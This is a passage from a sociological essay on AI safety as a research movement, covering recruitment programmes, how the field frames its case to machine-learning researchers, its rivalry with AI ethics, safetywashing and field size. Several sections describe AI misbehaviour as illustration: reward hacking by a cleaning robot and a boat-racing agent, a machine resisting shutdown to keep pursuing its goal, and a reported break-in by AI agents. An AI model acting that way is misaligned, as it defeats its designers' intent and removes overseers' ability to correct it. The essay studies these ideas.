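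BlueDot has tried to estimate how much its 2022 course on AI alignment affected participants' careers. Of the people who took the course, 123 later worked more or less full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of them already did so when the course began, so 105 entered afterwards. BlueDot used their career plans from 2022 and their survey answers from 2024 to estimate that 20 of the 105, fewer than a fifth, would not have entered without the course, and that it had helped the other 85 to make progress sooner. Self-reports are weak evidence, but an organisation has little reason to understate its own effect.

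Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, has argued that its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope to find a mentor. He also says many rejected applicants are very capable and have no better option. If he is right, MATS may make a large difference to the people it accepts, but the field doesn't necessarily grow by the same amount. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising newcomers out. If employers have a fixed number of posts, a MATS graduate who gets one may take the place of somebody else. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would make this look like a success for the programme, although the field would be no larger.

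### How members say they got in

Surveys of people already in the field support the view that personal contact matters, but they leave out everyone who had the same contact and went elsewhere. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. The survey was not limited to people in AI safety, and naming a group as an influence is a much weaker claim than saying one would have done something else without it. Chin and Rodskog were also recruiting people to start such groups.

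In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni what about the programme had made a difference to them and received 123 responses. MATS lists increased research or technical skill first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a reference from a mentor with 21. According to the written summary, alumni credited skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three categories are combined, for a total of 75 mentions. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. Still, many respondents valued things that a person cannot get by reading alone.

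None of these surveys tests the recruitment proposition, because none compares places that have sustained contact with places that don't. A project by Chin and Rodskog may make this comparison possible. They say dozens of leading universities could support a group but don't have one, and in July 2026 they announced a project to find founders there. If they chose at random which universities to start with, they could compare how many students from each university entered the field. Otherwise, groups would probably appear first where students were already interested.

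### Community and knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how these settings work together. They treat AI safety as an epistemic community, which they define as a group with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and ask how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain it. Their qualitative study traced the origins of the community's main ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and examined four sites where members develop and pass them on. CITP, the Princeton technology policy centre where Ahmed and her collaborators worked, lists the sites as career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The study largely excluded rival communities, such as researchers in AI ethics.

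Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on the risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her major decisions is also influencing how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues say that this story approximates a real path.

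Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other. Career advisers and forum users persuade people to work on AI risk. Some recruits write research papers or forecasts, which give later newcomers reasons to believe the problem is serious and urgent. A prize competition can do both at once, since it pays people for new ideas and introduces them to the community. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and continue to spread the community's ideas there. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders cannot evaluate the community's claims about AI without understanding how it has fused them with moral convictions.

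The description matches the programmes' own accounts. BlueDot teaches people, finds them jobs and funds their projects, and MATS fellows have contributed to more than 215 publications. But university departments also train people who then produce the research that attracts more students, and Frickel and Gross regarded this as an ordinary part of how a movement grows. Such a loop becomes a problem when people have to accept the community's conclusions to get in, or when members don't hear outside criticism. A qualitative study of four sites can show how such a loop might work, but not how many people joined through each site.

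The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed has since become more critical. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she argues that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility to China. Members repeat each other's warnings, and a forecast can seem more certain each time someone cites it. By 2026, though, the urgency also had sources outside the community, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents that July.

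### Open doors and similar people

Anyone can read the forums or apply for an introductory course, which makes AI safety easier to approach than most academic fields. MATS accepts technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. Access is more limited where money and mentors are scarce, and the records suggest that having the right opinions and acquaintances helps there.

MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 3.8 percent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1 percent in the highest-scoring fifth. The programme may select for agreement, or people who have studied the subject carefully may both give the expected answer and make better researchers. Most of the difference arose before applications reached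 the mentors. Among applicants for empirical research who did reach them, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Acquaintances mattered in a similar way. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of the rest. Here too, the tie may partly indicate ability, since someone who has worked for a safety organisation has had a chance to learn the job. McAdam found that ties helped people act on their commitment, and at MATS they may also help people get through selection. If so, a newcomer who has only read the forums starts at a disadvantage.

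Some of the homogeneity begins before anyone applies. The figures in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* show that women made up about 31 percent of the summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender, up from 24 percent three cohorts earlier. Among these applicants, 7.0 percent of women and 8.3 percent of men passed the mentors' bar, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Selection at MATS therefore explains little of the imbalance. People tend to recruit people they already know, so a movement that relies on personal ties will tend to keep drawing in people like its early members.

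Deference is harder to measure. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, in which the interviewer asked them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions. This request suggests that not everyone in the field formed views independently. The last question was whether the community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. According to Transformer, the 17 interviewees mainly complained about overly theoretical argument and insularity. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and the question invited criticism, but these were prominent members with little obvious reason to make the movement look bad.

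Another complaint is that recruitment can become an end in itself. *Now What?*, an essay on LessWrong, compares one common argument for field-building to a pyramid scheme. The argument is that people can multiply their impact by recruiting others, but if every recruit reasoned this way, nobody would do the research. MATS, which added a track for founders and field-builders in 2026, has to decide how many places to give to people who will mainly recruit others.

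### Whether to recruit the public

All these settings recruit people for research or policy work. In 2025 and 2026, members of the movement disagreed about whether it should also recruit the general public. Frickel and Gross would class a campaign to do so as a social movement.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy commentator Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. His first reason was that useful AI policies keep changing. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level or a fixed threshold of computing power would already be defending an obsolete demand. Experts can change their minds quickly, but supporters of a mass movement tend to see a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe a fall in the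 risk of extinction, so it would be hard to convince supporters that a change of policy was progress.

Leicht also expected other causes to take over the movement. To attract large numbers, its organisers would have to appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these concerns are easier to campaign on than loss of control.

Leicht thought the attempt to build a movement would endanger the expert credibility and genuine public support that AI safety already had. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Leicht attributed partly to opposition that politicians recognised as spontaneous. If wealthy donors were known to be building a movement, he argued, officials could dismiss even spontaneous opposition as paid for by them. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help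 moderate ones if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubted that the public could do so in AI safety, where the same funders might support both. He preferred narrower organisations that represent young people, workers or artists on the issues they already care about.

Transformer argued the opposite in 2026. Many voters already dislike where AI is going, and the movement's habit of working through experts and private meetings has left others to speak for them. These include populist politicians and industry lobbyists, whose main political fund says it has raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains. He wants the movement to ally with people who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because he holds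 the same unaccountable companies responsible for those problems and the extinction risk.

Both sides can cite recent events. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the online chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that a broad coalition could have channelled such anger into politics, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable violence against oil executives. Leicht's supporters could reply that the attack shows how easily opponents can associate the whole field with its angriest sympathisers. The Center for AI Safety faced a milder version of this problem after it hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction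 to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording.

In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long history of protest. Widespread unease about AI was evidently not enough to bring many people out. McAdam would expect this from his research, since attitudes only dispose people to act. A public campaign would have a better chance if it worked through unions, churches or parents' groups, whose members already know one another. Leicht's narrow organisations and McCoy's allied constituencies could both recruit this way, so the two men are closer on method than their dispute suggests.

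Transformer and Leicht still disagree about whether concern for extinction would survive such an alliance. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer takes this as a reason to join a coalition, because the issue is too unpopular to reach the agenda alone. To Leicht, the same result would suggest that the coalition would drop existential risk first.

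## How AI safety presents its complaint to machine-learning researchers

AI safety most needs to persuade machine-learning researchers, because they build the systems its members worry about. In 2008 the movement's leading writer predicted catastrophe and told these researchers that their main techniques were unsuitable. By 2016 the movement was offering them research problems they could study with those same techniques. The later approach probably won over more of them, but it also made it easier to describe ordinary machine-learning work as safety research.

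### The three tasks of a frame

In the sociology of movements, a frame is a simplified account of some part of the world that members use to attract supporters and discourage opponents. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the research, identifies three tasks that members use a frame for: naming a problem and its cause, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. The last task is separate because people can agree that a problem exists and still do nothing about it. How members describe the problem also tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable.

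Reasons to act can undermine one another. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, which left them feeling less able to do anything about it. They compensated by appealing to duty. Warnings of extinction from AI carry the same risk, since a researcher who thinks disaster is close and almost certain has little reason to start a five-year project.

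Four texts show how the complaint has changed. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) was a chapter in an academic book on catastrophes. Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers, but in it he criticised his own field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, came out of a meeting alongside a large machine-learning conference.

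| Text | Problem | Remedy | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A very intelligent machine with slightly wrong goals would use up what people need to live | A theory of "Friendly AI", worked out before anyone builds such a machine | Humanity could die out, and specialists take years to train |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Poorly designed systems cause accidents | Five research problems, with suggested experiments | Machine learning is moving into the real world, and researchers can start now |
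| Russell, 2019 | The field builds machines to pursue fixed objectives | Machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour | If the field succeeds on its present terms, people will lose control |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Nobody can yet ensure that increasingly capable systems are trustworthy | Research on building, assessing and controlling systems | Public trust leaves more room for innovation, and rivals can gain from sharing safety research |

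Yudkowsky's account of the problem left machine-learning researchers with little to do. He argued that neural networks were too opaque for a safe superintelligence, and that evolutionary methods did not reliably preserve the goal they were optimising for. Researchers who accepted this would have had to give up familiar techniques and help build a new theory almost from scratch. Within a few years neural networks dominated the field, which made his remedy even less attractive.

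### From smiling faces to a cleaning robot

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a proposal to train machines to value human happiness by showing them smiling faces. He objected that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. The designer wants happiness but rewards smiles because they are easier to recognise, and the machine produces smiles without happiness.

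*Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, makes the same point with a hypothetical office-cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little mess its camera detects. Throwing a sheet over the mess earns the same reward as tidying the room and takes less effort, so the robot uses the sheet. It could also switch off its camera. The paper calls this reward hacking, and a more capable robot would be better at it.

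The robot also illustrates the other four problems. It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer and nobody told it vases matter (negative side effects). It ought to ask before throwing away a phone, but it can't ask about every sweet wrapper, so its owners need a way to supervise it without checking everything (scalable oversight). While trying out new ways to mop, it must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

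Yudkowsky also had an example of this last problem, a story in which an army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story is probably a legend, but the failure it describes is familiar in machine learning. *Mind the Gap!* connects other parts of the 2016 list to the founders' fears. It links side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

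This was deliberate frame translation of the kind Frickel found in genetic toxicology. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

Restating the complaint for machine-learning researchers changed the argument as well as the tone. If a cleaning robot hides rubbish under a sheet to earn its reward, someone who notices can switch it off and change the reward. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depended on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine could gain power too quickly for anyone to correct the mistake. A researcher can accept all five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and reject that claim, so work on reward hacking is weak evidence that someone shares the founders' fears.

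The modest version had the advantage of being testable. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points by hitting targets along the course, and instead of racing it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets while its boat crashed and caught fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players. Benford and Snow say a frame has empirical credibility when its supporters can point to evidence for it in the world, and Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence in 2008.

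Russell brought back much of what the cleaning-robot example had left out. He objected to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and judge it by how well it achieves it. A machine that is certain its objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If the machine is instead unsure what its owner wants, it would treat the owner's attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was doing something wrong, and so by its own standards it should let the owner do so.

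The argument holds only if the machine believes that its owner usually knows what is good for the owner. If it becomes sure that it knows better, it no longer has a reason to defer. Russell also asked more of researchers than a list of open problems would, because his remedy required them to replace one of the field's foundations. But he asked this as one of the people who had taught them the standard model.

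The *Singapore Consensus* makes the mildest appeal of the four. Bengio and colleagues presented safety as a condition for public confidence and continued innovation, which would attract companies and governments that want more AI. Members of the movement now use different frames for different audiences, as green chemists did. Bengio also co-wrote the September 2026 paper that warned of an intelligence explosion, so the movement has not simply become milder over time.

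### What researchers find convincing

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns report an early attempt to find out which arguments worked. They showed introductory readings and talks to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical material written for a machine-learning audience, usually by other machine-learning researchers. Posts by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, ranked first. A more philosophical talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last.

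The result supports the framing proposition only weakly. Twenty-eight people is a small sample, Gates's own talk came second, and a favourable rating does not mean that anyone changed their research. The materials differed in author, length and argument as well as style. Steinhardt's posts partly defended the use of philosophical thought experiments about future AI, so the researchers did not reject everything philosophical. They may have been more willing to hear such a defence from another machine-learning researcher. Benford and Snow note that people generally find speakers with status and relevant knowledge more persuasive, and that peace groups enlisted former members of the defence establishment to speak at their rallies. Russell, Hinton and Bengio have had a similar role in AI safety.

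Larger surveys measure what researchers believe, which is only indirect evidence of what persuaded them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 480 people who work on language technology and found that 36 percent thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme wording. The survey mainly targeted the 6,323 researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, but only 327 of them (about 5 percent) took part.

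*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The survey received 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of about 15 percent. Respondents saw randomly assigned versions of some questions. One version asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10 percent.

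These answers can't both be right, because an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause. Naming a mechanism apparently made the danger easier to believe. This is stronger evidence about framing than the ratings that Gates and Burns collected, because people were randomly assigned to see one version or the other. But the estimates came from a questionnaire, and many respondents had probably never tried to estimate such a thing before.

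The share of respondents who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority rose from about half in AI Impacts' 2016 survey to about 70 percent in 2023. The surveys defined safety research broadly, and their examples included work on making models easier to understand as well as on long-term existential risks. About 15 percent of the people invited in 2023 responded, so even if all of them had received this question, those who wanted a higher priority would make up only about a tenth of those invited. The views of the people who didn't respond are unknown. AI systems also improved greatly between the surveys, so the increase can't show that better framing caused it.

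Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that examined their familiarity with the arguments. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concluded that communication should start with the basic concepts. However, lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who dismiss a subject seldom read about it.

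Researchers' training affects what evidence they will accept. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Most agreed that the field needed more evidence about how AI affects people, but technical researchers tended to value such research less than the others did. Several interviewees, including technical ones, complained that their colleagues reduce complicated harms to a single number. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so their sample is weak evidence about researchers outside the field. If mainstream researchers share this preference for measurement, though, a frame supported by a benchmark will have an advantage over one supported by interviews, even if the second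 describes a greater harm.

A frame can also prevail for reasons unrelated to its appeal. Benford and Snow cite a study that attributes the success of the "rights" frame in the American civil rights movement to who controlled funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed. AI safety has had few large donors, and companies employ many of its researchers. Technical framing may have become common partly because these donors and companies were willing to pay for technical work.

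### Engineers, scientists and guardians

Frickel and Gross treat self-concept as the basis of framing, and the four texts appeal to different self-concepts. *Concrete Problems* appeals to engineers, who expect machines to fail and take pride in preventing it. Russell made the same appeal when he remarked that civil engineers don't speak of "building bridges that don't fall down", since that is what building bridges means. On this view, a researcher who works on safety is doing the job properly. Howard-Grenville and colleagues call the equivalent in green chemistry a normalizing frame.

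*Human Compatible* also appeals to scientists, because Russell claims that the field has misunderstood its own subject. A theorist may find correcting that misunderstanding more exciting than repairing faults, but Russell's claim is also a criticism of everyone who has worked under the old definition.

Yudkowsky's essay and the later open letters address people who see themselves as guardians of humanity. This self-image gives the strongest reason to act but fits least well with most researchers' daily work. It also implies that colleagues who carry on as before are endangering everyone, which may offend them as moral appeals offended some chemists. A guardian who works for a company that builds the dangerous systems also has a credibility problem. Benford and Snow suggest that a frame loses credibility when people see a contradiction between what a movement's members claim and what they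 do.

The movement has changed its name as its audience has changed. "Friendly AI" described the product Yudkowsky hoped to see. "AI safety" sounds like a branch of engineering, and "alignment" sounds like a property a researcher could measure. *Mind the Gap!* reports that safety researchers often do treat alignment as measurable and use benchmarks in place of moral criteria, while AI ethics researchers ask whose values the system should match. Members of the movement who all use the word "alignment" may therefore have quite different goals.

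AI safety researchers can also choose among origin stories. One begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which gives the field two founders from outside computer science. Russell starts with Wiener and Turing, so the complaint appears to come from inside the discipline and to predate most of its techniques. Bo and colleagues mention a third origin in the ethics of technology and the engineering of safe industrial systems. All three have some basis in fact. Russell's version is the most useful to someone addressing a machine-learning conference, even though neither Wiener nor Turing organised a movement.

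### AI ethics as a competitor

The fourth dimension of framing is how a movement positions itself relative to its competitors. AI safety competes with AI ethics for much the same money, attention and recruits. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they also want machine-learning researchers to work differently.

*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, describes the main complaint on each side. Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about future catastrophe draws resources away from people AI is already harming, and that justice for them keeps being postponed. Critics of AI ethics argue that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to carry out.

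The first complaint depends on whether the two causes draw on the same resources. A donor who worries only about extinction would probably not have funded research on biased hiring software, but the two causes do compete for conference slots and for the attention of journalists and legislators. The second complaint is partly an objection to any critique of institutions, since a recommendation about who should control a technology can be clear even if a programmer cannot implement it.

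Benford and Snow would call the charge of distraction counterframing, an attack on the logic of a movement's own account. They observe that counterframing puts activists on the defensive but often makes them work out their proposals more clearly. Bo and colleagues report that AI safety broadened in response to its critics to cover subjects such as technical AI governance and the safety of whole systems, including their users.

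Roytburg and Miller overstate the agreement between the camps when they cite support for the pause proposed in a March 2023 letter as common ground. Gebru, Emily Bender and the two other researchers behind *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential critique of large language models, publicly criticised the letter for dwelling on imagined future systems and ignoring the harm companies were already doing.

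Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between safety and ethics research by examining who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 44.6 percent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 percent matched only ethics keywords and 9.5 percent were mixed.

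Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5 percent for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those that involved an ethics researcher. If two camps of similar size mixed at random, about half of collaborations would fall within a camp, so the separation is considerable.

However, the three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation has two camps and no mixed category, even though 51 percent of these 4,564 authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed group out of this calculation or assigned them to one side. Those authors had worked on both subjects, or at least used the vocabulary of both, and are the best evidence against a complete split.

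The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

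The study leaves out journals and preprints, and co-authorship does not show whether the two camps read each other's work. It also does not compare them with other neighbouring specialities. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition presumably also write most of their papers with colleagues in their own area, without any quarrel between the two fields.

Bo and colleagues cite an analysis by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) that distinguishes four ways the camps deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, peaceful coexistence in separate compartments, and critical bridging. The difference matters for the framing proposition because attacking a competitor can also put off the audience. A machine-learning researcher who sees two groups of critics denouncing each other has an excuse to ignore both. Critical bridging would remove that excuse, and the camps share technical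 interests, such as understanding how opaque models reach their decisions. It would also broaden AI safety's frame further.

### When capability work is called safety

Benford and Snow report a hypothesis that a frame covering more problems can appeal to more groups, if people see a plausible connection between the problems. They also report that movements that widened their frames often began to quarrel about ideological purity, efficiency and territory. In AI safety, the quarrel is about capability, meaning how much a system can do. Critics say that researchers and companies use the term "safety" for work that makes AI more powerful or more profitable.

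The charge also comes from inside the movement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), several of them at the Center for AI Safety, named it in *Safetywashing*. They tested many language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined the results into one score per model. They then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score.

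Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. For example, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, so a company could report progress on safety after simply training a larger model. Other scores did not improve with capability, including those on some tests of social bias and of resistance to users who try to get around a model's restrictions. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically with capability.

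A property can correlate highly with capability and still be important. People are better off if models tell the truth, whether or not anyone made a special effort to achieve it. But the correlation undermines the claim that safety research deserves the credit or needs separate funding. AI Impacts made a similar distinction in its surveys, defining safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks beyond what improvements in capability already achieve.

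Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a harder case. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped develop it in 2017 to teach machines goals that nobody can write down precisely. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

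Reinforcement learning from human feedback addresses a problem from the 2016 list, since the designer no longer has to specify a reward by hand. It also made language models much more useful, and so probably drew money into the race to build bigger ones. Bo and colleagues object to it for a different reason. They call it the field's most institutionalised way of involving people, but say it treats them as a source of training signals and leaves out how AI affects them.

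Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could develop better ones, and that companies would soon have found it anyway, so it had little effect on the pace of AI. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and nobody can observe what would have happened without him. But the alternative was to avoid any method that might be useful, which would have left safety researchers with little influence on how companies train their models.

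The strongest reply to the charge of relabelling is that a field usually gains entry to a discipline by using methods the discipline already respects. Genetic toxicologists, for example, used the same laboratory techniques as other geneticists. The overlap between safety and capability research makes safety research acceptable to mainstream researchers, and lets a doctoral student publish it and find a job afterwards.

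The reply justifies sharing methods, but not counting every use of them as progress on safety. Green chemistry spread while most of its adopters left out toxicity. AI safety is most at risk of losing the claim that people might be unable to correct a very capable system, a claim already missing from the cleaning-robot example. A researcher can work on reliability or helpful answers for years without considering that possibility.

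Counts of papers can't show how far this has gone. Roytburg and Miller identified 510 safety and ethics papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, but a search that begins with keywords will also find more papers when researchers adopt those keywords for work they would have done anyway. Interviewing researchers, as Maxim did with green chemists, and comparing their papers from before and after they adopted the label would help separate converts from people who had only changed their vocabulary.

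## A research field built largely outside universities

Most of the organisations that AI safety's members have built are non-profits, and many of its researchers work for AI companies. Frickel and Gross had universities in mind, so parts of their theory need adjusting to fit AI safety. The field has workable substitutes for departments, degree courses and journals, but no good substitute for tenure, so many members are limited in what they can say about their employers.

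### What the theory takes from the university

The theory involves four parts of academic life: secure posts for members, graduate students as recruits, outlets for publication, and departments. According to *R5*, which is anonymous, departments also reproduce a movement's identity and culture, but *R5* questions whether they are still so important.

Frickel's own book gave grounds for that doubt. Genetic toxicology never had departments, and more than half of its leaders in 1970 worked for government research institutions such as Oak Ridge. So the case that probably shaped the theory most was centred on federal laboratories. In *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, Hackett, Parker and colleagues describe science as work, which includes finding resources, doing research and protecting areas of inquiry. People can do all of this outside a university if they are paid.

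The academic assumptions seem best read as a list of what a movement needs: security, continuity, recruits and an audience. A tenured professor gets most of these from one employer, while an AI safety researcher often has to choose among them.

### Counting the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 others, then made an intuitive guess at the size of each after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The organisations average nine or ten people each.

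The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A rise from 100 to 500 in non-technical work over three years would be growth of 71 percent a year, but the post's model gives about 30 percent. Much of the apparent rise must come from organisations that the earlier count missed. One reader found an organisation listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Another reader pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. That would bring it close to the two to three thousand people that BlueDot's co-founder mentioned in October 2026.

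The post sorts organisations by research topic and does not separate companies, non-profits, universities and government. It counts 30 people at Google DeepMind, or 5 percent of the technical total, though a reader thought the team had more than 40. The author acknowledged that the count could also miss the many company employees who work on safety only part of the time.

Any such breakdown would depend heavily on what is counted. A list of organisations easily misses a professor who spends a third of her time on safety, along with her students. Roytburg and Miller counted authors instead, and their count includes more than 4,500 people who publish on safety or ethics. Many of them presumably work in universities and have never thought of themselves as part of a movement. So the claim that AI safety grew up outside universities is true of its organisations but may not be of everyone who publishes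 on the subject.

Jobs are scarce compared with the number of people training for them. An estimate from within effective altruism is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. At the growth rates in the 2025 headcount, the field would add only about 280 posts a year. The number of openings is probably higher, because the headcount misses people, some staff leave their jobs, and donors gave much more in 2026. But even with three times as many openings, most of the fellows would not get a job in the field.

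Frickel and Gross thought a tight academic job market encouraged dissent. In AI safety it could have the opposite effect, because the companies that the movement criticises are among the richest employers. Transformer reports that the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A fellow who can't find a post at a non-profit may well end up at an AI company, where dissent is riskier.

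### Departments, degrees and places to publish

For years, universities were not very welcoming to AI safety research. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. By late 2025, she called safety a very popular topic that had no trouble attracting students.

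Universities now have the students but often lack the equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger said many researchers think they must join a company to study the best systems. That belief is partly mistaken, because some company employees report having little more access than academics.

A few doctoral programmes have safety in their titles. King's College London and Imperial College London opened a joint centre for safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York later started one on the safety of autonomous systems. Both cover reliability in general, so a student who worries about losing control of AI is more likely to take an ordinary computer science degree under a sympathetic supervisor, such as Russell at Berkeley. Fellowships can replace some of this training, but a few months isn't long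 enough to gain the experience to supervise others. Employers are particularly short of researchers with that experience, and a doctorate is still one of the usual ways to get it.

AI safety had no conference of its own in 2021, but it has since gained some that it shares with neighbouring fields. A conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning began in 2023, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

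Most of the publication data come from the big general conferences. Silva counted 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, or 3.1 percent of all papers there. Roytburg and Miller's figures imply that about 2,870 papers matched only safety keywords, or 2.8 percent of all papers at the twelve conferences they studied. The two studies sorted papers by different methods, so their similar results are somewhat reassuring. Neither count includes preprints, journals or forum posts, so they can't show what share of AI safety research appears at conferences.

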